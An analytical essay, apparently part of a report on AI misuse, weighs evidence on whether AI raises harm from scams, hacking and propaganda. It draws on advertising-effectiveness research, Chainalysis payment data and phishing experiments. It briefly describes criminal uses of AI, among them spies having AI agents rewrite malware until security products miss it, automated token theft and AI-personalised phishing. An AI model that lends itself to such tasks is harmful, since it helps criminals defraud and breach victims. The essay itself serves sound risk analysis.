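A misuser can be right about a tool's benefits even when the total harm stays the same. The simplest example is when AI replaces paid staff, as it did for the hypothetical scammer who saved on labour. Real misusers also use AI for work that never reaches a victim. The Russian operator behind a radio station's propaganda in the Central African Republic had Claude write employment contracts, score the staff's articles and recommend whom to fire. That may have saved a lot of office work, but it contributed to the broadcasts only if the station used the savings to make more of them, or better ones.

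Competition between misusers can also let one of them profit from AI without increasing total harm. Suppose 100 people a month would fall for a certain scam and lose $500 each, and two gangs get 50 of them each. One gang adopts AI, answers faster and gets 70. It gains $10,000 a month and its rival loses $10,000, but the victims still lose $50,000 in total. The rival then adopts AI too, and each gang is back to 50 victims.

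Both gangs now use AI heavily and could correctly say they need it, since either would lose $10,000 a month by giving it up alone. Each gang's uplift is therefore $10,000 a month, but AI has added nothing to total harm. Adding up the uplift of individual misusers would give $20,000 a month of extra harm that doesn't exist.

Few victims belong to such a fixed pool. Some of the 20 people the first gang won over might otherwise have met no scammer. If that were true of half of them, total harm would rise by $5,000, half of the gang's private gain. But competition does limit some kinds of crime. *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (Hughes, Collier and Thomas, 2026) describes an earlier model of how criminal technologies grow, in which competition over resources is one of the things that eventually set a hard limit on growth. Hackers, for example, compete to exploit newly published flaws before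 the machines' owners can fix them.

Harm to others can also exceed the misuser's own gain. The French-speaking activist loaded the search engine with tens of millions of rows of personal data, including national health identifiers, and published it so that anyone could look up people affiliated with a political movement by name. The activist's motives were political, and any money the site earned could not measure how much exposure might harm the people listed. Owners of stolen AI keys suffer a smaller harm of the same kind, because they can get the bill whether or not the thief achieves anything.

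Lower costs can increase harm as well as save the attacker money, because they make more targets profitable, as with the scammer's second list of warier people. Suppose hackers can attack 100 large companies, with expected takings of $20,000 each, and 2,000 small ones, with expected takings of $1,000 each. If each attack costs $5,000, only the large companies are profitable, and hackers take $2 million in total. If AI cuts the cost to $500, the small companies become profitable too, and total takings double to $4 million.

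If the hackers could expect to take only $400 from each small company, those companies would still not be worth attacking, and the same 90% cut in costs would save the hackers $450,000 without increasing the victims' losses. The added harm depends on how many targets have expected takings between the old and new costs of an attack. It also depends on whether the hackers can handle all the extra targets, which in the original example means going from 100 attacks to 2,100.

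Some hackers can now work on something like that scale. One suspected ShinyHunters affiliate extracted more than 2,100 sets of login tokens, covering over 40 companies, in about 34 hours, and AI agents did nearly all the work. But large-scale searches don't always depend on AI. Another affiliate downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and searched them for passwords and keys with TruffleHog, a conventional scanning program, although AI may have helped to build the system around it. We can't tell from the adoption rule whether a hacker is saving money on the old targets or moving on to new ones, but we might be able to tell from a list of the hacker's victims before and after adopting AI.

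### Why bad tools might disappear

We can infer that a tool benefits misusers from their use of it, even if they aren't clever. A scammer runs the same kind of scam thousands of times, learns within days who has paid, and can cancel a tool subscription at any moment. Scammers who waste money on useless tools earn less than their rivals, and some quit scamming. Even if everyone picked tools at random, the scammers still in business after a few years would mostly be using tools that worked. On this view, continued use by experienced criminals is good evidence that a tool benefits them, and much better evidence than a newcomer's opinion.

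The criminal world seems well suited to such a process. Hughes and colleagues point out that new criminal ventures have no institution to protect them from predatory competitors and no major source of outside investment. A gang that lives on its takings can't lose money for years the way a legitimate start-up with investors can.

Some misusers also get feedback very quickly. Russian spies had AI agents monitor whether security products could detect their malware and, if so, keep rewriting it until it went undetected. The spies could tell almost at once whether the rewriting worked. The dating-app studio tracked which users had begun to suspect they were talking to a bot.

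For this process to weed out useless tools, several conditions have to hold:

- Misusers choose repeatedly and can easily stop using the tool.
- They see results soon enough, and clearly enough, to trace them to the tool.
- The person who picks the tool is the one who profits from the results.
- A useless tool costs enough to matter.
- Misusers who choose badly either leave or learn, and newcomers don't simply repeat their mistakes.

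To get from there to harm, misusers' profits must also rise and fall with their victims' losses.

The cost condition fails for exactly the tools that misusers can most easily adopt. A useless $35 tool reduces the hypothetical scammer's $3,000 monthly profit by a little over 1%, which is too little to put a scammer out of business. Competition can eliminate an ineffective tool if it is expensive, but not if it is cheap, so a low price weakens this argument as well as the adoption rule.

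Feedback is also noisy. A scammer who averages ten victims a month will often get seven or 13 by chance. If AI doubled the average to 20, the scammer would probably notice within a month or two. If AI raised it from ten to 11, it would take about seven years with AI and another seven without to distinguish the improvement from luck with reasonable confidence, so the scammer would keep or drop the tool on a hunch. Advertisers also repeat their choices for years and still often misjudge them.

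Quick feedback can also measure the wrong outcome. Users of the platform for manipulating Malaysian elections could set how many artificial views a politician should receive, and one request was for a million. A client watching the count rise on the dashboard would see right away that the system was delivering views, but not whether those views influenced voters.

Scammers who live on what they steal come closest to meeting all the conditions. Hackers who sell data or extort money meet most of them, though a few large payments can make their results very uneven. State propagandists meet few, because a government can go on funding them for reasons unrelated to their results, and neither they nor their superiors can easily tell whether anyone changed their mind. The same amount of AI use is therefore stronger evidence of benefit when it comes from an established fraud gang than from a propaganda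 office.

### Fashion, imitation and cheap experiments

Adoption can also spread for reasons largely unrelated to results, such as fashion. Hughes and colleagues, whose study of cybercrime forums found little disruption from AI so far, observe that cybercriminals often idolise technology entrepreneurs and copy their habits. If legitimate start-ups are all using AI, some criminals will want to use it too. But enthusiasm among legitimate firms doesn't guarantee success either. Hughes and colleagues cite an MIT study that found that 95% of business adoptions of generative AI failed. Critics have attacked that study's methods, and later research found early gains in some fields and few in others.

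Imitation is harder to dismiss as evidence that a tool works, because copying a successful person is often sensible. But people may copy a method into fields where nobody has tested it. Hughes and colleagues describe how users of a new technology tend to reproduce early successes from elsewhere instead of exploring all the possibilities. They also say that information spreads poorly among criminals, so a criminal may hear about a rival's success but not about the people who tried the same thing and gave up.

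Imitation also reduces the number of independent judgements behind a trend. If 100 hackers each test an AI system and keep it, we have 100 pieces of evidence that it works, but if 99 of them just copied the first, we have closer to one, at least until the 99 have had time to see their own results. The hackers in Anthropic's report who ran autonomous attacks had no connection to one another, which suggests they decided separately. But several of them used the same kind of free software, so their choices weren't entirely independent. A propagandist in the same report was preparing a course to teach others an AI workflow. If the course attracts students, adoption will rise whether or not the workflow persuades anybody.

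Buying a cheap tool doesn't even show that the buyer believes it works, because the buyer may only be trying it out. For a scammer who would gain $500 from one extra victim, a month's subscription at a total cost of $35 is a reasonable gamble if the chance of success is just over 7%. The scammer can be right to buy the tool while thinking it will very likely fail.

A useless tool can have many users at any given time if new people keep trying it. If 100 new misusers try it each month and all of them drop it after four weeks, the company will always find about 100 misusers on its system. Over a year, 1,200 people will have tried the tool and none will have kept it. To distinguish this turnover from 100 satisfied regular users, the company would need to know how long each person stays. Bans cut that record short, and switching accounts splits it up. Unless investigators link the accounts, a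 long-term user with 29 accounts looks like 29 people who tried the tool and left.

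## Why do people who buy advertising often misjudge its effects?

Like scammers and propagandists who use AI, advertisers pay for something they hope will bring in money or change minds, and they keep buying it year after year. *TV Advertising Effectiveness and Profitability* (Shapiro, Hitsch and Tuchman, 2021) reports that American firms spent $256 billion on advertising in 2019, including $66 billion on television. But heavy spending on a tool by people who want results doesn't prove that the tool works.

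People who buy advertising have often known little about what they were getting. In 1990 two marketing researchers wrote that belief in advertising had until recently been "largely a matter of faith". Lewis and Rao (2013) point out in *On the Near Impossibility of Measuring the Returns to Advertising* that American firms had by then spent about $4.6 trillion on promoting their products. Since then, economists have measured the effects of advertising far more carefully than anyone has measured the effects of AI on crime or propaganda, and they have learned a good deal about how buyers misjudge those effects.

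### Paying too much for television

Shapiro and colleagues estimated how television advertising affected sales of 288 brands of consumer packaged goods, such as soft drinks. Firms advertise where and when they expect to sell, so higher sales alongside more advertising don't show that the advertising worked. The researchers therefore used variation in advertising that came from how television stations sell airtime. Firms buy as much as 80% of it long in advance, and what they can add later depends on which slots are left in each local market and at what price. After the researchers accounted for seasons, national trends and lasting differences between stores, much of the remaining variation in advertising was close to random.

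They reported the results as elasticities, the percentage by which sales rise when advertising rises by 1%, counting sales up to a year later. The average was 0.023, and two thirds of the estimates were statistically indistinguishable from zero. Earlier reviews, which pooled published studies, had reported averages above 0.15.

This difference can turn a good investment into a bad one. Suppose a brand sells $100 million of goods a year, makes 30 cents of gross profit on each dollar, and is thinking of adding $200,000 to a television budget of $2 million. The elasticities in this example are the two averages above.

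| Elasticity | Extra sales | Extra gross profit | Gain or loss after paying for the ads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 (earlier reviews) | $1,500,000 | $450,000 | +$250,000 |
| 0.023 (Shapiro and colleagues) | $230,000 | $69,000 | −$131,000 |

A manager who trusted the earlier reviews would buy the ads. If the lower figure were correct, the firm would lose money, but the manager would have trouble detecting the loss because the ads would raise sales by less than 0.25 per cent.

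Using actual advertising costs, Shapiro and colleagues calculated that the ads in a typical week lost money for more than 80% of the brands. Only a third of brands made more profit with their whole advertising schedule than they would have with no advertising. Some brands therefore gained from advertising but did too much of it. Similarly, an AI tool could benefit misusers overall even if much of the heaviest use is wasted.

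These estimates are quite uncertain, and Shapiro and colleagues accept that advertising might be profitable for more brands if they did less of it. The method also assumes that firms can't aim their ads at brief local surges in demand. But firms in this business have large budgets and plenty of sales data, so the fact that so many appear to overspend needs an explanation.

### Crediting ads with sales that would have happened anyway

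People who buy advertising often misjudge its effects partly because ads tend to reach people who were already going to buy. The online marketplace eBay showed how much this matters by switching off some of its search ads, the links that a firm pays a search engine to put at the top of its results. *Consumer Heterogeneity and Paid Search Effectiveness* (Blake, Nosko and Tadelis, 2015) reports a series of these experiments.

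Someone who wants to buy a tablet on eBay might search for "tablet computer ebay". An eBay ad appears at the top of the page, with an ordinary link to eBay just below it. The shopper clicks on the ad because it comes first, and buys a tablet. eBay records the sale as coming from the ad. Without the ad, the shopper would have clicked on the free link and bought the same tablet.

When eBay stopped paying for ads on searches that included its name, most of the clicks moved to the free links. Blake and colleagues found that these ads had no measurable short-term benefit. For searches that didn't mention eBay, the company randomly varied its advertising between regions. According to an earlier draft of the study, summarised by Lewis and Rao, those ads raised total sales by an estimated 0.44%, and eBay lost 68 cents of every dollar it spent on them. eBay's usual methods had suggested far higher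 returns, because people who click on search ads are often about to buy anyway.

Even a slight tendency of this kind can be much larger than the effect of an ad. Lewis and Rao consider an ad that costs half a cent to show and a sale that brings in $30 of profit. The ad breaks even if it persuades one viewer in 6,000. If the people who see it were already one percentage point more likely to buy than those who don't, there would be 60 extra buyers in every 6,000 viewers even without the ad. Simply comparing the two groups would therefore attribute 61 sales to the ad when it caused one.

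Advertisers know about this problem and try to correct for it, usually by comparing people who saw an ad with similar people who didn't. *A Comparison of Approaches to Advertising Measurement* (Gordon, Zettelmeyer and colleagues, 2018) tested how well such corrections work, using 15 experiments on Facebook. In each experiment, Facebook randomly assigned some users to a control group that never saw the campaign. When the campaign's ad would have appeared for one of these users, Facebook instead showed the runner-up in its auction for the space.

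One retailer's campaign involved 25.5 million users. In the group that could see the ads, 0.045% bought something online, compared with 0.033% of the control group, a difference of 0.012 percentage points. Only 37% of the first group saw an ad, so the ads must have raised the purchase rate among those people by 0.012 ÷ 0.37, or about 0.033 percentage points. Of those people, 0.079% bought something, so about 0.046% would have done so without the ads. The lift, which is the percentage increase in purchases caused by the ads, was 73% when calculated from unrounded figures.

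Without a control group, the retailer might have compared users who saw the ads with users who didn't, and concluded that the lift was 316%. But the two groups differed in many ways. Those who saw the ads were older and more likely to be married, for instance, and Facebook's system is designed to show ads more often to people it predicts will buy. Some methods that adjusted for a long list of such differences came very close to the right answer for this retailer, but in another campaign the true lift was 2.4% and the closest estimate was 1,306%. For half of the campaigns, every method gave an estimate that was wrong by a factor of three.

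Better data and newer methods did not solve the problem. Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer (2022), in *Close Enough?*, repeated the exercise with 663 experiments and more than 5,000 facts about each user. They tried matching, which compares users who had similar chances of seeing the ad, and a newer technique called double machine learning. The table gives the median lift at three stages of a purchase.

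| Outcome | Experiment | Double machine learning | Matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early, such as viewing a page | 29% | 83% | 173% |
| Middle, such as filling a shopping cart | 18% | 58% | 176% |
| Late, such as buying | 5% | 24% | 64% |

For the late outcomes, which matter most to the advertiser, the better method gave a median almost five times too high. An error of this size can easily hide a loss. If a $100,000 campaign raises sales by 5%, worth $50,000 in gross profit, the firm loses $50,000. A firm that believed the lift was 24% would value it at $240,000 and probably run the campaign again.

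The researchers had richer data than advertisers usually get, and one of them worked for Facebook's owner, Meta. They doubt that advertisers or outside measurement firms could do better without experiments, because Facebook's reasons for showing an ad to one person and not another change from moment to moment and mostly go unrecorded.

### Why profit and loss look alike

A firm may not be able to learn whether its ads are profitable, even from a perfect experiment. In *The Unfavorable Economics of Measuring the Returns to Advertising* (2015), Lewis and Rao analysed 25 experiments in which large American retailers and financial firms spent a total of $2.8 million on online advertising. Most of the experiments reached hundreds of thousands or millions of people, yet the median confidence interval for a campaign's return was more than 100 percentage points wide. With an interval that wide, an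 advertiser might not know whether it had lost half its money or made a 50% profit.

Advertising's effects are hard to judge because people's spending varies enormously. Few people buy from a particular retailer in any given fortnight, but those who do may spend a lot. Lewis and Rao describe a typical campaign in which people spend $7 each on average, with a standard deviation (a measure of how widely individuals differ) of $75. The campaign costs 14 cents per person, and the retailer makes 50 cents of gross profit on each dollar of sales.

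To earn a healthy 25% return, the ads have to bring in 17.5 cents of gross profit per person, which takes 35 cents of extra sales. They break even at 28 cents of extra sales and lose a quarter of the money spent at 21 cents. The retailer is therefore trying to distinguish 35 cents from 28 or 21 when individual spending varies by $75.

Suppose the retailer runs an experiment with 2 million people, half of whom see the ads. The standard error of the difference between the two groups, which measures how much it is likely to vary by chance, is 75 × √(2 ÷ 1,000,000), or about 10.6 cents. If the true effect is 35 cents, a 95% confidence interval will typically run from about 14 to 56 cents, a range that extends from losing half the money spent on the ads to doubling it. If the campaign instead loses a quarter of the money, the interval will typically run from about zero to 42 cents. Most of the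 plausible results of either campaign would therefore also be consistent with the other.

A larger experiment would help, but the numbers soon become absurd. To have about a 91% chance of detecting a difference of *d* dollars per person in a standard one-sided test, each group needs roughly

n = 2 × (3 × 75 ÷ d)²

people. Halving the difference quadruples the number of people. The following table applies this formula, which follows from Lewis and Rao's, to their typical campaign.

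| What the retailer wants to tell apart | Difference in sales per person | People needed in both groups |
|---|---|---|
| A 25% return and no effect at all | 35 cents | 1.7 million |
| A 25% return and a 25% loss | 14 cents | 10.3 million |
| A 25% return and breaking even | 7 cents | 41 million |
| A 5% return and breaking even | 1.4 cents | 1.03 billion |

The last experiment would need a sample about three times the population of the United States. A retailer can reasonably hope to find out whether its ads have any effect, but finding out whether they are worth the money is much harder.

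Only three of the 25 experiments had enough statistical power to reliably distinguish a very high return of 50% from breaking even. None could distinguish a 10% return from breaking even, and even the most powerful experiment would have needed to be seven times larger.

Noise also makes the problem of ready buyers worse. In the typical campaign, seeing the ads explains only about five millionths of the variation in what people spend, even when the return is 25%. Any overlooked difference between people who see the ads and people who don't can easily explain more. More data of the ordinary kind doesn't help, because it makes the retailer's estimate more precise without removing the bias.

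### People who report on their own work

When nobody can be sure how well ads worked, judgments of them depend heavily on who writes the report. An employee or outside agency usually buys the ads, and often knows more about the results than the manager who pays for them. This creates what economists call a principal-agent problem.

Lewis and Rao imagine an ad buyer whose bonus depends on how profitable the manager believes the campaigns are. The buyer can report only the good results, or try several methods of analysis and keep the one that gives the highest figure. The manager can't easily disprove the report, since any honest check would be noisy too.

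When estimates of returns are noisy enough, a buyer can seem good at advertising without making up any numbers, by presenting only the campaigns that appear to have made money. If ten campaigns all exactly break even, and each estimated return has a standard error of 26 percentage points, the median in Lewis and Rao's experiments, about five will appear profitable by luck. Those five will have an average estimated return of roughly 21%, and the best will typically show about 40%.

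A sensible manager will discount such reports. But a manager who is equally sceptical of every glowing report will also give little weight to an honest account of a campaign that worked.

Some managers may not want to know whether their advertising is profitable. Shapiro and colleagues suggest that some expect their careers to suffer if it turns out not to be, and that working out a better strategy takes effort for which they get no reward. Others may sincerely believe in their ads because they have relied on poor analyses, or on published research that leaves out disappointing results. The researchers discussed these explanations with managers and thought that all of them might play a part.

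Measures of activity make it easier to avoid asking whether an ad increased sales. A marketing department can count how many people saw or clicked on an ad within hours and at almost no cost, and both numbers go up when it spends more. An experiment requires keeping the ad from some potential customers. Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer note that advertisers can come under internal pressure to skip the control group so that the campaign reaches as many people as possible. Without that group, the company loses its best chance of finding out whether the ad led people to buy anything.

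Firms that sell measurement can also make advertising look better than it is. In 2008 the president of comScore, a large supplier of data to websites and advertisers, wrote in the *Harvard Business Review* that measuring the effect of an online ad on online sales was "straightforward". The firm compared purchases by people who had seen the ad with purchases by people who hadn't, the same method that went badly wrong in the Facebook experiments. Its president reported a 300% improvement. Lewis and Rao observe that if ads had worked that well, they should have cost at least ten times as much as they did.

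### Why competition doesn't correct the mistakes

Lewis and Rao argue that competition puts little pressure on firms to cut wasteful advertising because firms don't see the waste. They found that similar firms had very different advertising budgets. For example, the online brokerages ETrade and TD Ameritrade had similar business models and reported identical gross margins, but ETrade spent 12.6% of its revenue on advertising, about seven times the share that TD Ameritrade spent. Both budgets could have been right if the firms differed in some way that the figures don't capture, but we would also expect such a gap if neither firm knew what its ads achieved.

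Public evidence may not do much to change how firms advertise, either. Rao and Simonov found in 2019 that few firms changed their advertising after the results of eBay's experiments became public. The experiments had attracted wide attention, and other firms could have copied them cheaply, since switching off a search ad costs nothing up front.

Buyers of other products also struggle to judge their effects. Lewis and Rao compare advertising to vitamins and other supplements, on which Americans spend about $20 billion a year although doctors disagree about whether they help healthy people. In one trial, 39,876 healthy women took either vitamin E or a placebo. The results were consistent with anything from a 23% reduction in the risk of heart attack to an 18% increase. If a trial of that size leaves the effect so uncertain, customers can't learn much from taking the pills themselves.

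### When advertisers are right

Some firms that ignored eBay's result may have had good reason to. Almost everyone has heard of eBay, and people who type its name into a search engine will probably get there with or without an ad. A smaller firm may depend on ads to be noticed. Coviello, Gneezy and Goette ran a similar experiment with a less famous firm and found in 2017 that its search ads worked. eBay's own result for searches without its name was also uncertain, because the estimate was a 68% loss but the upper end of the confidence interval was a 16% profit.

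Ads on Facebook usually have some effect too. The 663 experiments measured 1,673 outcomes, and the ads produced a statistically significant increase in 1,160 of them. If none of the ads had worked, chance would have produced about 42. For late outcomes such as purchases, about 60% of the lifts were statistically different from zero. These advertisers had chosen to run experiments, so they may differ from other advertisers, and the researchers' selection rule favoured campaigns with larger effects. Even so, the firms were mostly right that their ads worked, although the usual methods would have led them to overestimate their effects.

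Small effects can also be worth paying for. In Lewis and Rao's typical campaign, 35 cents of extra sales earns a 25% return but is only 5% of what people were spending anyway. The median lift for late outcomes on Facebook is also 5%. Whether such a lift is profitable depends on what the ads cost and how much the firm earns from each sale, so the lift alone doesn't show whether these campaigns made or lost money.

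Noise can lead firms to drop good ads as well as keep bad ones. If the retailer tested its ads on 200,000 people instead of 2 million, it would fail to find any effect 74% of the time, even with a 25% return. In nine of Lewis and Rao's 25 experiments, the most likely result was no significant effect even if the ads had paid for themselves. A manager who took such a result as proof that the ads had failed would cancel campaigns that were working. Anyone who concludes that AI has no effect on fraud losses because a small sample showed none makes the same mistake.

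The flawed methods sometimes underestimate the effect of ads. In one of the 15 earlier Facebook experiments, the true lift was 2.4%, but nearly every adjusted estimate was negative, some as low as −14%. An advertiser relying on these estimates would have decided that the ads were driving customers away. So we can't correct advertisers' estimates by reducing them all by a fixed amount.

### What this means for misusers of AI

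Scammers who use AI can easily make the first of these mistakes. Suppose a scammer lets a chatbot handle everyone who replies within an hour and answers everyone else personally. People who reply quickly are probably more interested, so the chatbot's conversations will lead to more payments even if it is no better than the scammer at persuading anyone. The scammer could test this by assigning replies at random, but that would mean giving some of the best prospects to what looks like the worse method.

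The hypothetical scammer from earlier takes an average of $5 per person approached, with a standard deviation of about $50. The standard deviation is therefore about ten times the average, roughly the same ratio as for Lewis and Rao's retailers. So scamming does not in itself give clearer feedback than retail does.

However, a scammer may be looking for a much bigger effect than advertisers, who pay for ads that raise sales by a few per cent. Effects that small are very hard to detect. If AI doubled a scammer's takings, the effect would be 20 times as large as a 5% lift, and detecting it would take only about one four-hundredth as many people. A scammer working alone also has no boss to impress, though a propagandist who reports to a ministry does, much like the ad buyer with a bonus.

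Continued spending is stronger evidence that a tool works when buyers get good feedback, because they are then less likely to keep a tool that doesn't work. Suppose a tool is initially as likely to work as not. If feedback is poor, perhaps 90% of buyers would keep a tool that works and 80% would keep one that doesn't. Learning that a buyer has kept the tool then raises the probability that it works from 50% to only 53%. If feedback is good, perhaps 90% would still keep a working tool but only 20% would keep a useless one, and the same observation raises the probability to 82%. These percentages are invented, but the advertising studies suggest that poor feedback is common even among large firms with professional analysts.

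## Do scammers who use AI take more money?

Scammers should be better judges of their tools than most advertisers, because they see each payment and usually know which conversation led to it. But they don't know what the same victims would have paid without AI. Outsiders know even less, so they have to infer the answer from payment records, experiments on volunteers and national loss figures.

### What scammers use AI for

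The most detailed account of scammers' daily practice concerns romance baiting, in which a scammer spends weeks befriending or courting someone online and then persuades them to invest in a fake cryptocurrency platform. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan et al., 2025) reports interviews with 145 people who had worked in these operations, many of them survivors of human trafficking. The researchers began asking about AI in late 2024, and all 34 people they interviewed after that reported daily use of ChatGPT. Workers routinely used it to polish drafts, translate, and write replies based on the chat so far. Fewer than 35% described more ambitious uses, such as one worker answering several victims at once.

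The cases in OpenAI's *Scam operations* (2025) look much the same. The table compares them and the dating apps that Anthropic found on the three factors of harm: attempts, success rate and damage per success.

| Task | Example | What it could change |
|---|---|---|
| Translation | Fake investment firms run from Cambodia and Nigeria wrote to people in several countries | Attempts, by opening up new countries |
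| Fake profiles | A Cambodian operation wrote detailed biographies of invented investment experts | Success rate |
| Scripts | Another staged a group chat in which half a dozen fake investors discussed their trades | Success rate |
| Choosing targets | Nigerian scammers asked how to reach wealthy Latin Americans with social media ads | Damage per success |
| Running many conversations | The dating-app studio's 4,700 AI characters | Attempts |
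| Office work | A scam centre in Myanmar drew up schedules and assigned dormitory places | Only the scammers' costs |

Using AI for any of these tasks may also only save the scammers money, as when a gang replaces its translators with ChatGPT and writes to the same people. OpenAI concluded that all the scam operations it had banned that year used AI mainly for scale and efficiency, but it didn't report how much any of them took from victims.

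In the dating apps, AI could also affect how much each victim paid. Anthropic's figures imply about 94 AI messages per user in a fortnight, or nearly seven a day. Users paid to keep talking once they had used up their allowance, so a character run by AI, which doesn't get tired or bored, could bring in more money from the same person.

### What the payment records show

Chainalysis traces cryptocurrency payments through blockchains, the public ledgers that record them, so it can see some of what scammers take and some of what they buy. Burns Koven (2026), in *Written Testimony of Jacqueline Burns Koven*, presented the firm's findings to a US Senate committee in January. She compared scams that had visible payment links to AI vendors with scams that had none. The vendors were Chinese, often did business on the messaging app Telegram, and sold face-swapping software, deepfake tools and language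 models.

The last row of the table divides daily revenue by daily transfers.

| | Link to an AI vendor | No link | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average takings per operation | $3.2 million | $719,000 | 4.5 |
| Median daily revenue | $4,838 | $518 | 9.3 |
| Average transfers per day | 35.1 | 3.89 | 9.0 |
| Daily revenue per transfer | $138 | $133 | 1.0 |

Burns Koven inferred that AI lets scammers handle more victims at once and also makes the larger scams more persuasive. If AI had persuaded victims to send bigger sums, we would expect each transfer to be worth more, but transfers to AI-linked scams and to other scams are worth almost the same. Nearly all of the difference in daily revenue comes from the number of payments, which suggests that the AI-linked scams differ more in scale than in persuasiveness. But we can't rule out better persuasion, because it could also produce more payments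 if more of the people approached gave in or if each victim paid more often. Chainalysis can't count the people who never paid, so it can't tell what share of those approached gave in.

The figures per transfer are also rough, because they divide a median by an average, and a few very large operations can raise an average without affecting the median. Mixing the two can give badly wrong results. For example, dividing the average takings of the scams without a link by their median daily revenue implies that they ran for 1,388 days, or almost four years.

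Journalists have combined the ratios too. The Next Web's *Crypto impersonation scams grew 1,400% as AI supercharged fraud* described the AI-linked scams as earning 4.5 times the revenue on nine times the activity, and concluded that they were reaching more people and persuading more of them. But the revenue ratio covers an operation's whole life, and the activity ratio covers a single day. Even if both covered the same period, the average transfer would be half as large, which would not suggest that the scams were more persuasive.

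Scams with no recorded cryptocurrency payment for AI tools may also have used AI. Burns Koven notes that many scammers buy AI tools through ordinary payment channels, which Chainalysis can't see. If most gangs use ChatGPT, as the interviews suggest, she was comparing gangs that buy specialised AI products in cryptocurrency with gangs that mostly use AI in some other way. That would tend to understate how useful AI is to scammers.

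Gang size creates the opposite error, and probably a larger one, because big gangs have more money, more staff and more reason to buy tools of every kind. As an invented example, suppose 100 large gangs take $6 million each and 900 small ones take $400,000 each. Half of the large gangs buy AI tools, but only 50 of the small ones do, and the tools are useless.

| | Large gangs | Small gangs | Average takings |
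|---|---|---|---|
| Bought AI tools | 50 | 50 | $3.2 million |
| Did not | 50 | 850 | $711,000 |

The buyers take 4.5 times as much as the others, just as in Chainalysis's data, although AI has added nothing.

Chainalysis's results for other purchases give good reason to take this possibility seriously. According to Burns Koven, scams that use phishing kits (packages for setting up fake websites) are 688 times more effective in dollar terms than regular scams, and scams that buy social media accounts in bulk are 238 times more effective. A kit surely helps, but it is hard to believe that a scammer who was taking $1,000 could buy one and start taking $688,000. More likely, the buyers are serious operations rather than dabblers. If comparing buyers with non-buyers exaggerates the value of a kit this much, the same bias could easily account for a 4.5-fold difference between gangs that buy AI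 and gangs that don't.

Chainalysis is also more likely to spot a payment to an AI vendor if a gang makes many transactions, much as AI companies are more likely to catch heavy users. Since blockchains record the date of every payment, the firm could instead compare each gang's takings before and after its first AI purchase. This would control for lasting differences in size between gangs, but it wouldn't rule out that gangs buy AI when they are already expanding.

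### Who clicks on AI-written emails?

Large gangs can't choose to be in the AI group of an experiment, because the researchers decide who gets which message. Most of the experiments are about phishing, which means sending someone a deceptive message to get them to click a link, hand over a password or send money. Security researchers call it spear phishing when the message is tailored to the recipient.

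Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, recruited 101 people, mostly through universities, and told them to expect targeted marketing emails. They randomly assigned each person to one of four kinds of message:

- Ordinary spam, edited until it got past email filters: 12% clicked.
- An invitation to join a research project, written by human experts and identical for everyone in the group: 54% clicked.
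- A personal email, for which AI both researched the recipient and wrote the text: 54% clicked.
- The same kind of AI email, with a person checking and correcting it: 56% clicked.

The uplift depends on what the phisher would otherwise have done. Someone who would have sent the spam gets 4.5 times as many clicks. An expert who would have written a good email anyway gets no extra clicks but saves a lot of time. When the researchers did the same work by hand for four people, they took about 34 minutes per person, while the AI did it for roughly four cents.

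Each group had only about 25 people, so the equal scores of AI and human experts are weak evidence that the two perform equally well. A 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from AI doing about 28 percentage points worse to 28 better. The gap between AI and spam is too large to be due to chance in such small groups, but the participants had told the researchers where they studied and what they worked on, which made them easier to research than strangers.

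These click rates have since been widely repeated. In 2025 Microsoft reported that 54% of recipients clicked on AI-automated phishing emails, compared with 12% for standard attempts. SC Media's *Higher phishing success, profitability seen with AI emails* also repeated Microsoft's finding that AI could make phishing up to 50 times more profitable. Heiding and colleagues had published all three numbers the year before, so Microsoft's probably come from the same 101 people and shouldn't count as independent confirmation. Elsewhere, Microsoft describes AI-driven phishing as only three times more effective than traditional campaigns. *Evaluating Large Language Models’ Ability to Automate Spear Phishing* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2026), the journal version of the experiment, reports the same rates as the original.

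The 50-fold increase in profit comes from a model rather than from the experiment, which involved no money. In the model, a phisher's expected revenue from an email is

chance of a click × chance that a click leads to money × money per success

Heiding and colleagues measured a 54% click rate both for emails written by AI and for emails written by human experts. They used industry estimates for the money made per success, $136. They found no credible figure for the chance that a click leads to money, so they used the median rate at which clicks lead to sales in legitimate marketing, 2.35%. That gives 0.54 × 0.0235 × $136, or about $1.73 per email, in both cases.

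The difference in profit comes entirely from the cost of writing. In the model, an expert takes half an hour to write an email and the AI takes one minute. If the phisher's time is worth $5.47 an hour, the average wage in Russia, the expert loses about $2 an hour and the AI user makes about $95. The AI's email does no more harm to each recipient than the expert's would, but total harm rises if the phisher uses the 29 spare minutes to target more people.

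The profit estimate depends heavily on the borrowed 2.35% rate. In marketing, that rate varies from 0.6% to 7.9% between industries, and over that range the AI user's estimated hourly profit goes from $18 to $339. Heiding and colleagues also left out the time it takes to turn a click into money, and they acknowledge that their profit estimates are probably too high.

### Larger trials and longer conversations

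A much larger field experiment supports the idea that personalised emails get more clicks. In *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (2026), Czybik, Kouam and colleagues built a system that looks up an email address on the web and uses what it finds to write to the owner. They tested it on 7,700 people. According to the phishing-training company Phishing Tackle, personalised messages had nearly three times the click rate of generic ones and cost about three cents each.

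Personalisation caused the near-tripling in clicks, and people could personalise messages before AI. But at 34 minutes per person, writing to everyone in the trial by hand would take about 4,400 hours, or more than two years of full-time work. With AI, at three cents per person, the whole campaign would cost $231. Hardly any criminal would have paid for that much manual work, so nearly all the extra clicks in a campaign of this size would be attributable to AI.

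Personal details can make phishing emails more persuasive, but they can also backfire. Francia, Hansen and colleagues (2026), in *Engineered Persuasion*, had 180 American workers judge AI-written emails that they knew were simulated phishing. The emails used four levels of detail, from just the person's workplace to the name of a colleague and a project they shared. Each extra level raised the odds that someone would say they'd click by 28%, so the odds roughly doubled from the lowest level to the highest. If 20% said they'd click at the lowest level, about 34% would at the highest. But wrong or vague details made people suspicious. These were survey answers, and people may behave quite differently in a busy inbox.

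A victim who clicks may still lose no money, because they may recognise the fake website or refuse to enter a password, or their bank may stop the transfer.

Gressel and colleagues tested something closer to a complete scam. They asked 22 volunteers to chat on WhatsApp for a week with two people, supposedly for research on how relationships form online. One of the two was actually an AI system that added typos, delayed its replies and went quiet overnight unless the volunteer wrote first. At the end of the week, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app. The AI persuaded about ten volunteers (46%), and the human partners persuaded about four (18%). Volunteers also reported significantly more trust in the AI and sent it most of their messages.

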